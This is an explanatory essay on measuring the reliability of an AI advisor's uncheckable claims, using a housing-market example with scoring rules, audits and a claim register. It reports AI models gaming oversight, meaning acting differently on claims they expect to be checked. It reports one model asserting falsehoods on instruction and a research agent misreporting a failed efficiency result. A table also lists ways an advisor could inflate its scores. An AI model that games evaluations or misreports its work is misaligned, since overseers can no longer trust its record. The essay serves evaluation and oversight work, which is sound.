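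The assumption that the same process is at work often fails within a single answer. The advisor may look up last year's mortgage rate, calculate the quarterly forecast from past frequencies and write the explanation without consulting anything. The service can estimate how much this matters by testing the advisor without its tools. If its accuracy on checkable claims falls from 95% to 70% without web search, 70% is the better guide to its accuracy on claims where a search would find nothing useful. The service can also keep old answers and score any claims that new data have made checkable, though these may be easier to get right than the claims that remain uncheckable.

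Training pressure is the hardest to rule out. Suppose an advisor is right 60% of the time on every kind of claim, and its developer then trains it only on questions that a program can grade, raising its accuracy on those questions to 90%. Its accuracy on other claims might rise to 85% if the new skills carry over, or stay at 60% if they don't, but the service's record would show 90% in both cases.

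Let q be the chance that the skills carry over. The expected reliability on uncheckable claims is then

0.85q + 0.60(1 − q)

If a claim is worth acting on only when it is more than 75% likely to be true, q must be above 60% for the service to be useful. Checking another thousand gradable claims would make the 90% estimate more precise but reveal almost nothing about q.

The result could be worse if people rate the answers that a program can't grade. Raters who can't tell whether an explanation is true may reward one that sounds confident or familiar. Training would then make explanations more persuasive, and their accuracy could fall below 60%.

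Scoring rules can also distort the claims that testers do check. Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* quotes a 2025 post in which OpenAI argued that most evaluations encourage "guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty". If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right improves the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing helps only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

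Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. A test that counted only right answers would have ranked Mythos 5.1 above Mythos 5.

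A model may also behave differently if it can tell which claims someone will check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what a test result means. An advisor that did this could take more care when forecasting next quarter's prices than when forecasting prices in 2036. Overseers might not notice the difference by reading its reasoning, since OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could.

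The company that deploys an advisor can create incentives too. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models when instructed to assert falsehoods it judges fairly harmless. A mortgage broker could instruct an advisor to present buying favourably. A record collected without that instruction would not apply to the broker's version, so an overseer needs to log the instructions as well as the answers.

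Developers can test for training effects by leaving a whole class of gradable claims out of training and grading those claims afterwards. OpenAI uses a similar design in some security tests, where half the hostile prompts came from an attack program that had supplied no training data. If an advisor trained on other subjects also became better at housing forecasts, the service could reasonably raise its estimate of q. In the biology study by Igoe and colleagues, calibration carried over to a new field much better than discrimination did, which suggests that such gains may be partial.

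### What developers disclose

Only developers can run many of these tests, so outside overseers depend on what developers publish. The system cards for two leading models released in September 2026 are of little help in judging how reliable each model is on different types of claims.

OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often Astra's response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The card doesn't break these results down by domain, claim type or horizon. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test selects difficult cases. The test will also rarely include mistakes in uncheckable claims, because users can flag only the errors they notice.

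The card reports health results separately. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. The scores are points for meeting listed criteria, adjusted for answer length, so they don't measure the share of Astra's medical claims that are right.

Even the overall error rate was unstable. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back over the same period, so the cause was probably a change in the measurement, not in Astra. OpenAI attributed variation of a few points to differences in the exact model version, the surrounding software and the test run. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gives barely any detail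 about the hallucination test and omits even the number of items.

An earlier OpenAI card seems to have been more useful in that it gave error rates for both individual claims and whole responses. According to Aigazine, it reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. Someone relying on a whole answer, rather than a single claim, needs the higher figure.

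Anthropic's card covers factual errors, honesty under pressure and abilities in domains such as law, healthcare and the life sciences, but its table of contents has no section on forecasts or time horizons. Anthropic replaced the model within ten weeks (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so even a detailed record would soon have described an old version.

A more useful disclosure would give the number of claims tested in each class, their average stated confidence, the share that were right, and the model version and instructions. It would also explain any later change to the figures. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that explaining such changes should be an industry norm.

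### Tracking reliability from outside

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a program to track the reliability of politicians, pundits, companies and other public figures. The program would collect their past statements, date them and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. It would check facts against primary sources and predictions against outcomes, and rate each type of claim separately. It could also warn users when someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another. The same design would suit an AI advisor, whose statements are easier to collect than a public figure's.

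Forethought estimates that checking a claim could take thousands of tokens and that a useful record needs hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. The total cost would range from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, checking 1,000 claims with 5,000 tokens each would cost between $40 and $200, which is at most one cent per user for a service with 20,000 users.

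One objection to the proposal is that claims can be vague. Forethought would average a claim's score over its plausible meanings. Suppose "prices are under pressure" is given a 60% weight for meaning "prices will fall" and a 40% weight for meaning "prices will rise more slowly". If prices then rise more slowly, the claim scores 0.4. This is workable, but an overseer can insist on a definite claim, which would be better.

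For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust or labelling the claim as controversial. The first option lets people pick sources that favour the advisor they already prefer, so an institution should fix its sources before scoring. Forethought also expects unreliable public figures to attack the tracker, promote rival ones or sue. It proposes publishing the full method as a partial defence. Forethought believes errors in the ratings could be small enough for the ratings to be useful, but it doesn't measure those errors.

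Forethought's second proposal, tests of "epistemic virtue", is more useful for uncheckable claims because some of these tests can be run without knowing the right answer. In a flip test, the tester changes a detail that should make no difference, such as which company or political side a claim would favour. The housing service could ask the advisor why prices fell, once on behalf of a buyer and once on behalf of a seller. If the answer is mortgage rates for the buyer and a temporary loss of confidence for the seller, at least one answer is unreliable. As with other consistency tests, passing doesn't show that the explanation is right.

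Other tests would reward calibration and penalise hedging. In "pedantic mode", a program would list every claim a careful reader could attribute to the model and check each one against sources. The model would lose points for any statement that could be read as false.

### Auditing the evidence behind a claim

An overseer that can't check a conclusion can still check how the advisor reached it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose this for AI agents that write research reports. They want each agent to produce a map that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. They suggest four measures:

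- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Suppose the housing service audits a report with ten claims and 12 citations. Eight claims have complete paths, so coverage is 0.80. Nine citations support their claims, so soundness is 0.75. The report mentions one of four conflicts between its sources, so transparency is 0.25. The transparency score would worry the service most, because a reader of the report can't see the other three conflicts.

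An audit can catch false claims in an AI agent's report. The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but the method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, yet the agent's report described an improvement in efficiency. Rasheed and colleagues note that evaluators needed hours to trace the error through the code and logs. A map linking the goal to the measured computation would have exposed it much faster.

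Contradiction transparency has a serious gap, because it counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. An agent that finds five studies supporting its explanation and misses five against it has no conflicts to disclose. An auditor therefore needs to run a separate search. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate their measures with one small example instead of testing them on many reports, so it is uncertain how much the measures help in practice.

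Some audits check much less than their names suggest. One audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) confirmed that reference files existed and that the article cited them. It didn't establish that the references support the article's claims, and the paper notes that it doesn't replace a separate audit of each claim.

The reviewer should also be independent of the writer. Rasheed and colleagues warn that AI reviewers often work from the same record as the AI writer, so they check whether a report is consistent and miss errors made earlier. *ARIS* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that checks the experiment, links the results to claims, and then gives the manuscript and raw files to a reviewer that has not seen the earlier conversation. The paper recommends a reviewer from a different family of models. Its agreement should count for more by Goldman's reasoning,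 though models from different companies may still share training data and mistakes.

An audit can confirm that the 85% in the renter's ten-year forecast comes from six decades of prices, but no source can confirm that the next decade will resemble those six.

### How to game a granular scheme

Once an overseer scores claims by class, an advisor can improve its scores without becoming more reliable. If a developer trains the advisor to raise its scores, any wording that raises them becomes more common, whether or not anyone intends it.

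| Move | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Recast a forecast as an explanation | "Prices will fall next quarter" becomes "Higher rates are weighing on prices". | A separate program classifies each claim before anyone knows the outcome. An explanation that implies a future event must come with a forecast of it. |
| Choose a longer horizon | "Next quarter" becomes "within five years". | The overseer requires forecasts for fixed dates, including near ones. |
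| Hedge | "Prices will probably fall" becomes "Prices could fall". | The advisor must give a probability, and the overseer calculates its Brier score. |
| Omit claims likely to fail | The advisor makes no forecast for difficult towns. | The overseer sets a list of required questions and scores a missing forecast as if it were the past frequency. |

A longer horizon delays scoring and can also make a forecast easier to get right. Suppose house prices fall in half of all quarters, and the quarters are independent. A forecast that prices will fall in at least one quarter within five years sounds like a warning about the housing market, but it is almost certain to be right.

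Hedging worsens an advisor's expected Brier score, but only slightly. If an advisor believes a claim is 70% likely but reports 50%, its expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.25 (lower is better), so a tester would need many forecasts to notice the difference.

An advisor can raise its measured accuracy much more by leaving out forecasts. Suppose 60 of its 100 forecasts would be right. If it leaves out 30, of which 20 would be wrong, its accuracy rises from 60% to 71% (50 out of 70). Declining to answer can also show good judgement, so the overseer should publish the share of questions answered alongside the accuracy.

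Forethought worries that trackers could reward people for being boring or for deleting old statements that turned out badly. It suggests that trackers also record who makes interesting claims and who deletes statements. It proposes varying the tests of AI systems from time to time so that developers can't train for one fixed measure. If every question changed, old and new scores couldn't be compared, so an overseer could keep some questions and replace the rest.

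### Two entries in a register

The housing service can combine these methods in a register, a dated log that sets how it will score and use each claim. The table shows entries for two claims the advisor made on 5 December 2026: its quarterly forecast, and its answer to renters who asked why local prices fell last year. All the details are invented.

| | Forecast | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | There is a 70% chance that the official local price index will be lower for March 2027 than for December 2026. | Prices fell last year mainly because higher mortgage rates reduced what buyers could bid. |
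| Also logged | Advisor version, instructions and sources; the class (quarterly forecasts, 55% right at this confidence); the past frequency of falls (50%) | Advisor version, instructions and sources; the main rival explanation (employers stopped hiring); two implications that distinguish them |
| When scored | 20 May 2027, using the first published figures | 1 March 2027 for sales data and 1 September 2027 for employment data |
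| Rule of use until then | Show 55% instead of 70%. Recommend waiting only to renters for whom it pays at a 55% chance. | Present both explanations. Don't base a recommendation on either one alone. |
| Reasons to review the rule early | A new advisor version or changed instructions | The same, or an audit that finds a source doesn't support the claim |

Before the outcome was known, the service chose the record for quarterly forecasts over the one for housing claims, so it can't switch later to whichever makes the advisor look better. Waiting is worthwhile for the renter only above 60%, so the renter would not be advised to wait.

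If the index falls, the advisor's 70% forecast scores 0.09 and the service's 55% forecast scores 0.2025. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.3025. The class record changes from 220 right out of 400 to either 221 or 220 out of 401, so the rule stays the same. The forecast counts as one outcome, even if 20,000 renters saw it.

The first implication logged for the explanation is again that bids fell more among borrowers than among cash buyers. The second is that prices also fell in nearby towns where employers kept hiring. As before, each finding has an 80% chance if rates were the main cause and a 20% chance if hiring was, and the service initially treats the two explanations as equally likely.

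| Result | Chance that mortgage rates were the main cause | Rule of use |
|---|---|---|
| Both implications hold | 94% | Present mortgage rates as the probable main cause. |
| One holds and one fails | 50% | Continue to present both explanations. |
| Both fail | 6% | Withdraw the explanation. |

These figures assume that no third cause was responsible and that the two tests are independent given the true cause. If builders had completed an unusual number of homes, for example, both implications could hold even though mortgage rates played little part. The service should therefore add any serious new rival explanation to the register and look for an implication that distinguishes it from the others.

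After 100 such entries, the service could count how many of the advisor's explanations passed their tests. It would then no longer have to infer the reliability of explanations entirely from the advisor's record on facts and forecasts.
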